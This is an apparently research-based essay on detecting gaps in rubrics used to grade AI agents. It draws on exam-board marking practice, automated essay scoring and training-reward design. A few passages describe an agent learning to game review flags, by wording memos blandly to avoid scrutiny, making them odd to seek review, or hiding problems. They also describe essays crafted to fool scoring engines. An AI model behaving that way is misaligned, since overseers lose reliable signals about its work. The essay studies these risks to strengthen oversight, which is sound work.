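A flag from any check means only that the rubric may lack something, so a person has to decide whether it does. If it does, someone also has to change the rubric, or the next decision of the same kind will get the same misleading score. Exam boards had to solve this problem long before anyone graded AI agents.

### What examiners do with unexpected answers

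AQA's *GCSE History Paper 2 Section A/A Mark scheme* (2020), from one of England's main exam boards, includes a procedure for answers that the scheme doesn't cover. Before marking starts, each examiner studies some students' scripts, and the examiners then agree on how to apply the scheme. Alternative answers that the scheme leaves out are "discussed and legislated for" at this stage. An examiner who later finds an unusual answer that nobody has raised must refer it to the Lead Examiner.

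The same document tells examiners that its content list is only a guide and that they "must credit other valid points". AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019), an annotated guide to such documents, explains that a scheme can't contain every possible answer, so examiners must use their professional judgment. It adds that they all work from the same scheme to keep marking consistent.

An examiner who credits a point the rubric doesn't list gives the student a fair mark immediately, but another examiner may reject the same point, and neither will hear about the other's decision. Referring the point to a senior examiner produces one ruling that everyone can follow, but it takes longer and uses the senior examiner's time.

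Neither document draws a precise line between the two. A reasonable line would separate new ways of meeting an existing criterion from considerations that no criterion covers. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes leasing infusion pumps, which the rubric's writers never thought of. Leasing is clearly a real option, so a grader can count it under "alternatives" without asking anyone. None of the six criteria covers revocability, so a grader who notices that it matters should refer the case. A grader might not notice, though, because the delegation memo doesn't look unusual.

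### How automated essay scoring sends work to people

Automated essay scoring uses a similar procedure. Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, uses an engine called e-rater, which predicts an essay's score from features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation. It also issues "advisories" that flag essays that are off topic, repetitive or otherwise odd. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, explain that an advisory generally means the score is unreliable. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay typically goes to a person.

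Some advisories exist because someone deliberately looked for a weakness. In the research for *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), experts tried to write essays that the engine would score too high or too low. Essays that repeated the same paragraphs earned undeserved credit at the time, and later versions of the engine flagged such essays. The experts did by hand roughly what Tkachenko and colleagues' negative probe does with a model.

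Cahill and colleagues added a flag for essays from Babel, a program that strings rare words into grammatical nonsense to fool scoring engines. Their classifier separated Babel essays from genuine ones perfectly. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human experts had already given each of those the lowest score or judged it impossible to score. This flag creates almost no work for reviewers, but its developers knew what they were looking for. A flag for coverage gaps has to catch considerations that nobody has described yet, so it will probably be much less precise.

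Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some advisory flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that the engine would score differently from people. A hospital should therefore record how often each type of flag is right.

ETS has also used e-rater to check human scores. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* describes this arrangement for the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. One person scores the essay, and if that score differs from the engine's by more than half a point, the essay gets another human reading. An inaccurate engine therefore creates extra work for reviewers. When Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the model to imitate training on weaker candidates, the need for adjudication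 under check scoring rose by 5% to 8%.

The most detailed figures come from Texas, where a scoring engine marks written answers in state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 answers in reading and language arts. The engine scored all of them, then people rescored 28.2%, and their scores replaced the engine's.

| Reason for sending an answer to a person | Answers | Share of total |
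|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the engine's score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or unusual pattern of scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |

The answers flagged as low-confidence were harder to score. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% of the time in the low-confidence group. But pairs of human scorers also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers (78.9%, compared with 84.8%). Some of these answers were hard for people to score too, so sending them to one person doesn't guarantee the right result.

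The flag for unfamiliar content comes closest to detecting coverage gaps. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from a regional education service centre, includes answers with ideas the engine does not recognise in its list of those that get a special code. The closest measure in the technical report is the proportion of an answer made up of words from the engine's training sample. For every question, experts gave zero to at least 97% of the answers that this measure flagged, and the Texas Education Agency is considering no longer sending them to people. Neither a good new idea in ordinary words nor the delegation memo would trigger the flag.

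### When a review is worth its cost

Human review is expensive. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, after it introduced the scoring engine. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. A pipeline therefore needs a rule for deciding which flagged cases a person should review.

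Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged decision contains a gap, $L$ the loss from letting a wrong grade stand, and $c$ the cost of a review. If nobody reviews the decision, the expected loss is $pL$. If someone does, the hospital pays $c$ and, assuming that the reviewer is right, avoids the loss. A review is worthwhile when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a wrong grade costs the hospital 400 dollars and a review costs 12. A flag is then worth reviewing if its chance of being right is above $12/400$, or 3%. At 5%, the expected loss without a review is 20 dollars, so the flag is worth reviewing even though it is wrong 19 times out of 20. At 2%, the expected loss is only 8 dollars, which is less than the review costs.

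The rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow showed that a recognition system should leave a character unidentified when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for doing so divided by the penalty for a mistake, assuming correct answers carry no penalty. An error there meant choosing the wrong character from a known set. For a coverage gap, $p$ can't come from the grader's confidence in its six verdicts, because all six can be right even when the rubric doesn't cover the case.

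A better estimate of $p$ is the share of past flags of the same type that reviewers upheld, but it takes many reviews. If 5% of flags of one type are right, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 are all false alarms. It takes about 100 false alarms in a row to be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of such flags are right. Complaints from people affected by a grade may be right more often. About a third of the tests that Dallas sent for rescoring went up, according to the News-Journal, though the district presumably chose tests it expected to go up.

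The simple rule needs two corrections. First, reviewers miss some gaps, and if they catch only 60%, the threshold rises to $12/(0.6 \times 400)$, or 5%. Second, finding a gap also helps with later decisions. If the hospital expects two more decisions with the same gap, each with 400 dollars at stake, a reviewer who catches every gap could prevent losses of 1,200 dollars, and the threshold falls to 1%. For example, reviewing decision A, the revocable grant of authority, wouldn't change its grade, because the score is right despite the gap. But the review could lead to a new criterion that catches decision B, the irrevocable one.

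### When reviewers can take only a few cases

The rule assumes that the hospital can always pay for another review. If its reviewers can review only a fixed number of cases, they should choose those with the largest expected losses. Suppose they have time for two of these five cases (the numbers are invented).

| Flagged decision | Probability of a gap | Loss from a wrong grade, in dollars | Expected loss, in dollars |
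|---|---|---|---|
| Grant irrevocable authority | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Sell spare ventilators abroad | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| Buy pumps that only the maker can repair | 25% | 800 | 200 |
| Buy medicinal leeches | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Order gloves from a new supplier | 40% | 50 | 20 |

All five expected losses exceed 12 dollars, so with enough reviewers the hospital would review every case. If it can review only two, it should choose the authority and the ventilators. Ranking by probability alone would choose the gloves and the pumps, and the hospital would sign away its authority without a review. A third review would avoid an expected loss of 200 dollars, so the hospital should be willing to pay much more than 12 dollars for it. If some reviews take longer than others, the hospital should rank cases by expected loss per hour of review.

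Decisions arrive one at a time, so the hospital can't rank a case against others it hasn't seen. Texas handles this by sending human reviewers the answers whose confidence falls in the lowest tenth. It actually sent 16.4%, because the state retrained the engine during the testing period and both versions could flag an answer. A percentile keeps the workload fairly predictable, but it sends about the same share whether the engine is doing well or badly. If the hospital suddenly began delegating many of its contracts, it would need more reviews, but a fixed percentile would leave most of the new decisions unreviewed.

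### What the reviewer should see first

The reviewer needs the agent's original request, the memo, and the contract, since the memo may leave out a clause. They also need the rubric, any record of deliberate exclusions, the verdicts, and the reason for the flag. Showing everything at once is quickest, but a reviewer who first sees six "met" verdicts and a score of 1.0 may look for reasons to agree with them.

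The Texas Education Agency doesn't show scorers the engine's score, to keep the two scores independent. This is a sensible precaution, but the agency didn't test whether seeing the score would change scorers' judgment. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that people tend to rely too much on AI systems, which is an indirect reason to hide the score at first. Seeing the rubric first might similarly influence reviewers by making its six questions seem like the whole task.

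Some evidence suggests that people think of different criteria before and after they see an answer. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts, ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. All three groups wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after seeing a model's answer. Experts often thought of theirs from the prompt alone. After seeing the answer, all three groups wrote more similar criteria, based on what it contained. A reviewer who starts with the memo may therefore overlook things that are missing from it.

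These results suggest an order for the review.

1. Read the request alone and list what would matter in a good decision.
2. Read the memo and the contract, then judge the decision and give a reason.
3. Read the rubric and the record of exclusions, and look for a criterion that covers the reason.
4. Read the verdicts, the score and the flag, and note any change of mind.

The drawback is that a reviewer who isn't told to look at the termination clause may take an hour to find a problem that would otherwise take a minute, or may miss it. The hospital could follow all the steps in order for large commitments and show the flag immediately for small ones. Recording when reviewers change their minds in step four would also show whether the flags help or mislead them.

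The reviewer should be able to report an unintended gap in the rubric. The reviewer should also be able to report a wrong verdict, missing evidence, or an omission that the rubric's authors still have good reason for, because none of these requires a change to the rubric.

### Training rewards for cases that are waiting

A review may take days, but a training run needs a reward within minutes. The pipeline can drop the flagged response, give it a neutral reward, or use a provisional score until the reviewer decides. With GRPO, the training method described earlier, the effect depends on how a response compares with others in its batch. If $R_j$ is the reward for response $j$, its advantage is

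$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent writes four memos about the same request. Three score 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. The fourth grants irrevocable authority, scores 1.0 and gets a flag. A reviewer will eventually grade it 0.30.

| Treatment of the flagged memo | Reward | Its advantage |
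|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | No direct effect |
| Neutral, using the average of the other three | 0.67 | 0 |
| Neutral, using a fixed value | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Provisional, using the rubric score | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| The reviewer's eventual grade | 0.30 | −1.39 |

The provisional rubric score is the most dangerous choice here because it trains the agent to grant irrevocable authority while the ruling is pending. If the agent produces many such memos before the reviewer responds, the habit may already be well established.

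A fixed reward meant to be neutral also biases the agent. In this batch, 0.50 is below average, so the agent learns to avoid flags. It can do that by negotiating a better contract, or just by describing the same contract in blander language. In a weaker batch, where the other memos scored 0.17, 0.33 and 0.33, the same 0.50 would give the flagged memo an advantage of +1.41. A struggling agent would learn to seek review, perhaps by making its memos strange.

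Dropping the memo, or giving it the average of the others' scores, has both effects, but more weakly. Training reinforces good memos and discourages bad ones, so a flagged memo does worse than a good one but better than a bad one. An agent that expects a low score can still gain by flagging. Published work on training with rubrics doesn't seem to compare these treatments for cases awaiting human review, so these predictions rest on the formula alone.

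Dropping the memo seems the safest of these choices, as long as the hospital tracks the share of flagged memos during training. A steady rise could mean that the agent is seeking review, and a sudden fall could mean that it has learned to hide something. After the ruling, the agent can retry the request under the revised rubric, which is better than reusing a memo that an earlier version of the agent wrote.

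*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) takes a related approach without human reviewers. It sorts batches of responses by how much they differ and how well the rewards distinguish them. It trains the model on informative batches and leaves out those whose responses are too alike. It stores batches where the rubric failed, presumably because different responses got similar rewards, and uses them to improve the model that writes rubrics. A batch containing A and B would be a good candidate to store.

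### Turning a ruling into a rule

If the reviewer confirms that the rubric should have covered revocability, the hospital can add a criterion, narrow the rubric's scope, or record the ruling as a precedent.

A new criterion has to be general enough to apply to other cases, but not so broad that it rejects good decisions. "Can the hospital revoke the outside agent's authority within 30 days?" would help only with contracts like this one, while every decision to construct a new building would fail "Is the decision reversible?" A better criterion might be "Can the hospital get out of the commitment and, if not, does it get something worth the lock-in?"

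The seventh criterion's weight matters as much as its wording. If it has the same weight as the others, B scores 6/7 (about 0.86), which is still higher than the 5/7 (about 0.71) for a revocable contract whose memo fails two of the original criteria. If the hospital considers an unjustified lock-in unacceptable, it should make the criterion essential, so that failing it reduces the whole score to zero.

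The new criterion also affects the scores of routine decisions. Every glove order will pass it, so an order that used to score 5/6 (0.83) will score 6/7 (0.86) without being any better. The hospital should record which rubric version produced each score and avoid comparing scores across versions.

Narrowing the scope is better when the reviewer suspects that the rubric omits other factors besides revocability. The hospital could limit the rubric to purchases it can cancel and send every grant of authority to a person until it has seen enough of these grants to write a separate rubric. This takes more reviewer time per decision, but such grants are rare.

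A precedent records a case, the ruling and the reason for it, so that graders can consult it when a similar case comes up. Precedents suit rulings that are too specific to become criteria, and several on the same point may show how to word a criterion. But graders still have to recognise that a new case is similar, which again means judging similarity from the text, with the same problems as before.

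Before adopting a revised rubric, the hospital should test it on known cases. It should score A above B and leave C, the routine glove order, at the top of the scale. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) automates this kind of test by comparing candidate rubrics on artificial pairs of responses, and it discourages unnecessary criteria. Its main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the model making the comparison may misjudge responses whose quality it can't verify, and a long contract could easily be one of these.

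### Regrading earlier decisions

Other decisions may have received the same misleading score before anyone noticed the gap. The six original verdicts on each past memo remain valid, so a grader needs to apply only the new criterion. The hospital can start with standing contracts and other continuing commitments, where the answer is most likely to matter.

Texas carried out a large regrading of this kind in 2026. Content experts reviewed short typed answers that, in an official's words, "may not fit neatly into the original rules". The official gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The extra credit improved the state ratings of nine schools and five districts. The scoring engine hadn't marked any of these answers, so the omissions were in rules people had written for simpler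 items.

Texas didn't lower anyone's score, which seems fair to students who couldn't have known about a new rule. The hospital has a different purpose and needs to lower B's score, because someone may use that score to decide whether to trust the agent with more contracts.

Regrading can't undo training that has already used the old score. The developer can continue from the current model with the new rubric or return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. *RARE* (2026) shows how to measure a revision's effect. Its experiment on video scripts trained two copies of a model from the same checkpoint for 20 more steps on the same data, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. The revised rubric led to better scripts for all three types of video, according to evaluation measures that stayed fixed. The copies differed only in their rubrics, so the improvement came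 from the revision, but 20 steps are too few to show whether it would last.

### Criteria that change as people grade

Reviewers often can't write down everything that matters until they have seen some outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024, after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The participants graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets.

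Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most were. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant knowingly gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with previous grades.

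The study was small, and all participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen. Szymanski and colleagues have since confirmed the effect with experts and ordinary users in two other fields. Experts wrote new criteria in response to errors in the answers, and ordinary users in response to gaps. The models did neither, which is a reason to keep people involved in revising rubrics.

Criteria drift isn't always an improvement. Adding a criterion after seeing an irrevocable contract fills a gap, but relaxing "every" to "most" because the model keeps failing just lowers the standard. A hospital whose agent never manages to negotiate an exit clause might gradually decide that exit clauses don't matter. Whoever approves a revision should ask whether it reflects something learned about good decisions or just what the agent usually does.

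### Revising rubrics during training

Much of the newer work has a model revise the rubric while another model trains on it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with criteria written by people. At each training step, the model being trained and an earlier version of it each answer the same prompt eight times. Another model compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed, and the pipeline adds these to the rubric before calculating the reward.

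Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday and scientific questions. The table shows results for the version that compared answers with those from the previous training step.

| Test | Human-written rubrics only | With criteria added during training |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4% | 56.5% |
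| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.9% | 80.5% |

Much of the large gain on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, disappears after the adjustment for length. Comparing answers still seems to help. When the model that writes criteria saw only one answer at a time, the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1%. Comparison may also explain why Rezaei and colleagues got useful criteria from a model even though Szymanski's models didn't respond to errors or gaps. The prompt Rezaei and colleagues used explicitly asked which differences between two answers the rubric didn't cover.

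They also prove a result about missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would move the model if the rubric were complete, and $g_R$ the direction in which it actually moves. Let $w_I$ contain the weights that the missing criteria should have had. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]} \; \|w_I\|_1.$$

The square root measures how sensitive the model's responses are to changes in its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total size of the missing weights. The largest possible error in training shrinks as the rubric leaves out less weight, which supports filling gaps, especially important ones. But this is only an upper limit on the error. Nobody can calculate it without knowing what is missing, and it assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights. It also doesn't guarantee that a criterion proposed by a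 model is one of the missing ones.

The method has two weaknesses for the hospital. Nobody approves the new criteria, so the agent could train on a requirement that the hospital would reject. The prompt also requires the model to base every criterion on one of the answers rather than its own knowledge, which keeps the criteria relevant. But, like comparing drafts from several agents, this is unlikely to reveal an omission that all the answers share, whereas a human reviewer could think of a contract that no agent has written.

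Most later methods instead try to keep a rubric useful after the model meets all its criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the model that writes rubrics at every training step so that the criteria become more demanding as the trained model improves. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps accepted criteria in a memory for later grading. It retires those that no longer separate good responses from bad ones and removes the oldest when the memory is full. This memory resembles a collection of precedents, but, like the removal step in Tkachenko and colleagues' pipeline, the method could discard a criterion on revocation because routine orders always pass it. The hospital should therefore let only a person remove criteria that came from a reviewer's ruling.

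## Testing whether a detector finds real gaps

Before relying on any of these checks, the hospital would want to know what share of gaps they catch. That requires a count of all the gaps, including those nobody has noticed, which have no labels. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work on grading code, where their measurements can't show how often a rubric omits a requirement.

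Models can't reliably supply the labels. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had models look for faults in physician-written rubrics for 525 medical conversations. GPT-5.4 judged that 97.7% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied, and a majority of five models agreed for 89.1%. Some of these gaps may be real, since the rubrics averaged only about two criteria each. But no person checked the labels, and models often find fault with sound rubrics. Pairs of models also agreed poorly about which faults were present (average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault), although the same models agreed closely (0.74 to 0.88) when they applied the criteria to answers.

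A tester can instead create gaps on purpose, wait for people to discover real ones, or have someone search a random sample of decisions.

### Deleting a criterion on purpose

The tester knows where a seeded gap is because they made it. Suppose an expert writes a seven-criterion rubric for the hospital, and the seventh is whether the hospital can get out of the commitment. The test could have four steps.

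1. Choose a decision that meets all seven criteria, such as A, the revocable grant of authority.
2. Have a model change as little as possible so that the decision fails the seventh criterion. This produces something like B, the irrevocable grant.
3. Grade the new version on the other six criteria, and discard it if any of those verdicts changed.
4. Run the detector on B with and without the seventh criterion, as in the paired test described earlier. It should flag B only when the criterion is missing.

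Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, used edits like the one in step two to compare model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics. On 105 health questions, they had a model minimally edit answers so that they failed every criterion in one rubric. The edited answers also scored substantially worse on the other rubric. Making an answer fail only one criterion should do less unintended harm to the rest of the answer, but step three is still necessary.

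Deleting a criterion may not create a gap if another criterion covers the same thing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when they removed facts from clinical notes to see whether model judges would notice. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed a check by a panel of models, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In the hospital's case, the tester should check that no other criterion, such as "frame", explicitly mentions a way out.

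The run with the criterion in place matters because a detector can catch every planted error by flagging nearly everything. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a judge checking for content in the wrong section of a clinical note found the planted error in all 126 damaged notes, but it also flagged 28 of 40 undamaged notes.

The prompt shouldn't reveal that something is missing. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes 120 prompts that told a model auditor that exactly one trading record had been tampered with. One altered record could break several rules, so when an auditor reported only one violation, the experiment couldn't show whether it had missed the others or had stopped at one because of the prompt.

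In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models detected planted omissions and how often they raised false alarms. The models reviewed answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers. Some keys were complete, some had two wrong entries added, and some had two correct entries removed. On vocabulary questions, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter version found 37.5% of the missing entries but also suggested more than five unnecessary additions for each complete key.

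They then gave GPT-5.1 an easier task with a list of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", for deciding which words belonged in the key.

| Planted error | Errors caught | Same kind of edit made to complete keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry added | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30.3 points |
| Correct entry removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | 9.2 points |

GPT-5.1 detected 63.6% of omissions, a rate 9.2 points higher than the rate at which it added words to keys that were already complete. The 95% interval for this difference includes zero, so the model may not have been detecting omissions at all. On the vocabulary questions the difference was negative, though some of the additions counted as unnecessary there may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked.

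Answer keys differ from rubrics, and newer models may do better. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1 could write nearly perfect keys itself when it had a mechanical rule to apply, but no such rule can produce a complete list of what matters about a supply contract.

### What RIFT can diagnose

Aich and colleagues introduced faults into rubrics to test RIFT, their taxonomy of nine rubric failures. They started with 60 expert rubrics, half for professional work and half for technical computer tasks, and damaged each one in eight ways. They tested the ninth failure, bad weighting, separately. To simulate missing criteria, they deleted half of the rubric.

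For each rubric, they took 17 measurements before and after the damage. Some were simple counts, and others used simulated experts. For example, five simulated experts voted on whether each criterion was essential. If $n$ of $N$ experts vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2},$$

so a criterion with four votes out of five gets 0.6, and one with no votes gets −1.

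A simple classifier used the changes in these measurements to name the fault with 75.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.7% when asked directly. The comparison favours the classifier, which had information about how each damaged rubric differed from its original, while the model saw only the task and a single rubric. The model also had to recognise undamaged rubrics, which it rarely did, whereas the classifier only had to choose among the eight faults.

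Missing criteria are especially hard to detect without the original rubric. The clearest sign of this fault was that rubrics had 7.3 fewer criteria on average than their originals, and the remaining criteria looked as sound as before. A rubric in use has no intact original, so the hospital can't tell from a count of six whether there should have been seven. Aich and colleagues note that diagnosing such a rubric would require norms from a larger population of rubrics. Norms might show that six criteria is low for contract decisions, but they wouldn't identify revocability as the missing one.

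One of the 17 measurements seems more promising. Simulated experts read the task without the rubric and list its objectives. The measurement compares the importance of those objectives with the weight the rubric gives them. It fell when criteria were missing, but only by about 0.38 standard deviations, and it fell by the same amount when the criteria were too rigid or too easy to game. It also can't detect a missing objective unless a simulated expert thinks of it.

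RIFT diagnoses rubrics rather than individual cases, so even if it correctly found that the hospital's rubric lacked a criterion, the diagnosis would be the same for a glove order as for B. The hospital would still need a way to find which decisions the omission affects.

### Why deleted criteria may be easier to notice

A detector's results on seeded gaps, which testers make by deleting criteria from a rubric, probably overstate how well it would find real gaps. An expert has already thought of each deleted criterion, so other experts, and models trained on what experts have written, can probably think of it too. A real gap exists because the rubric's writers overlooked something, and other people and models are more likely to overlook it as well. Deletion may also leave clues. If a rubric asks about price and quality but not delivery, a reader may notice that the usual third item is missing.

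There doesn't seem to be a direct comparison of the two, but research on faults that nobody planted gives some support. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), auditors from three model families all failed to flag 57 of 110 defective cases. In most of the missed cases, the written specification didn't determine the right answer. The exact number depends on the definition, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the research, so this is fairly weak evidence.

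*VADE* (2026) tested an inspector on defects that a second worker had already found by solving the same problems independently. The inspector, who could see both the evidence and the original analysis, found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. It found most cases of missing evidence and most numerical errors, but missed 16 of 28 cases where the analysis was internally consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The memo for B is similar because nothing looks wrong with it when it is read alone.

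### Freezing a rubric and waiting for amendments

A time-split test checks a detector against gaps that people discover later. The hospital freezes a copy of its January rubric and runs the detector with it all year, including on new kinds of decision. In December, it collects the criteria that staff added to the live rubric and applies them to the year's decisions. If staff added a criterion on revocability in September, the hospital can check whether the detector flagged the delegation contract in March.

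The people who amend the rubric mustn't see the detector's flags, or the gaps it found would be more likely to end up among the labels than the gaps it missed. The detector's model should also predate the amendments, so that it can't have learned about them in training. An amendment that reflects a new law or a change in what the hospital wants doesn't show that the January rubric had a gap.

No published study appears to have tested whether a detector finds real gaps in a grading rubric. In the closest study, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models audited 50 bioinformatics tasks by comparing the instructions, reference solutions and scoring methods. Independent experts had revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of these, and the five models together identified 20. But the revisions changed the questions and answers,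 not grading criteria, and the test didn't involve new kinds of task.

The models also reported many things that the experts hadn't changed. At least one seems to have been a real problem, because a reference solution dropped two samples and the instructions didn't mention it. All five models flagged this, but it didn't match any expert revision, so it lowered the models' measured agreement with the experts. A time-split test would have the same weakness. If the detector flags a decision and nobody has amended the rubric by December, the flag might be a false alarm, or the staff might not have noticed the gap yet.

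Some existing records could provide material for such a test. *Chitchat with AI* (2025) analyses a questionnaire about companies' carbon emissions that changes every year, so its rubrics are expected to change too. A researcher could apply one year's rubric to the next year's answers and check whether a detector flags what the new questions cover. Many of the changes follow changes in policy, though, so the researcher would have to separate these from changes that correct earlier oversights.

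### How many flags would be correct

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when gaps are rare. Suppose the hospital grades 10,000 decisions, and 1% fall outside the rubric's intended coverage. A detector that catches 80% of these and flags 5% of the rest will flag 575 decisions, 495 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a gap | 80 | 20 | 100 |
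| No gap | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Reviewers would see 575 cases, of which 80 (14%) contain gaps. In a seeded test with 100 gaps and 100 sound cases, the same detector would raise 80 correct flags and five false ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct. A developer who reported only the 94% would mislead the hospital about the workload.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of decisions contain gaps, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

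$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}.$$

If only 0.1% of decisions contained gaps, 1.6% of the flags would be correct, below the 3% needed to justify a review in the earlier cost example. At the original 1%, the hospital would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct.

An 80% detection rate may also be optimistic. Fox and colleagues found that ordinary model judges were close to chance at telling a complete clinical note from one with a missing fact. Their better methods first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked the note for each one. One method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. At these rates, the hospital's detector would find about 25 gaps among 292 flags with the first method, or 37 among 651 with the second. Either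 way, fewer than a tenth of the flags would be correct. The hospital's task is also harder in one respect, because it has no transcript that contains everything the rubric should cover.

### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged cases shows how many flags are correct but not how many gaps the detector missed. To estimate that, the hospital can have people review a random sample of the unflagged decisions. If a share $p$ of these contain gaps, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, assuming the reviewers recognise every gap they see. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

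$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the hospital reviews 300 unflagged decisions and finds no gaps, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of unflagged decisions contain one.

But 1% of the 9,425 unflagged decisions is about 94 gaps that the detector could have missed. It caught 80, so the audit shows only that it caught at least 46% of the total (80 out of 174). In the example it actually missed 20, and an audit of 300 decisions would miss all of them more than half the time. To show that the detector caught at least three quarters of the gaps, the hospital would have to review about 1,060 unflagged decisions without finding a gap. It would probably find one, because a sample that large would contain about two of the 20 missed gaps on average.

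The hospital can use its reviewers' time better by auditing some groups more heavily. If only 50 unflagged decisions involve long contracts or grants of authority, reviewers can check all of them and only a random sample of routine purchases. The hospital should then report the groups separately, or weight each group's results by its actual size, so that the extra checks don't distort the overall estimate.

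The audit can't be more reliable than its reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with silent defects that passed hidden automated checks. Depending on the task, between 8% and 75% caught the defect. Their average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5, so it gave little indication of which defects they had missed. People may still be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues found that their model judges were much worse at catching omissions than errors, but they cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors.

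If the hospital's reviewers recognise only 60% of the gaps they see, an audit of 300 decisions that finds no gaps puts an upper bound of about 1.7% on the rate of missed gaps, or 156 missed gaps. The hospital could estimate the reviewers' recognition rate by adding seeded gaps to the audit, but the estimate would probably be too high if deleted criteria are easier to notice than real omissions.

A second reviewer would help catch what the first overlooks through inattention, but not a consideration that neither thinks of. Chen and colleagues show that this limit applies even to a reviewer with perfect judgment. Suppose the reviewer can always tell whether a consideration matters, but only after naming it. If they never name revocability, everything they check will look the same whether or not the rubric needs a criterion for it. A clean audit therefore puts an upper bound only on the number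 of gaps that the reviewers were able to recognise.
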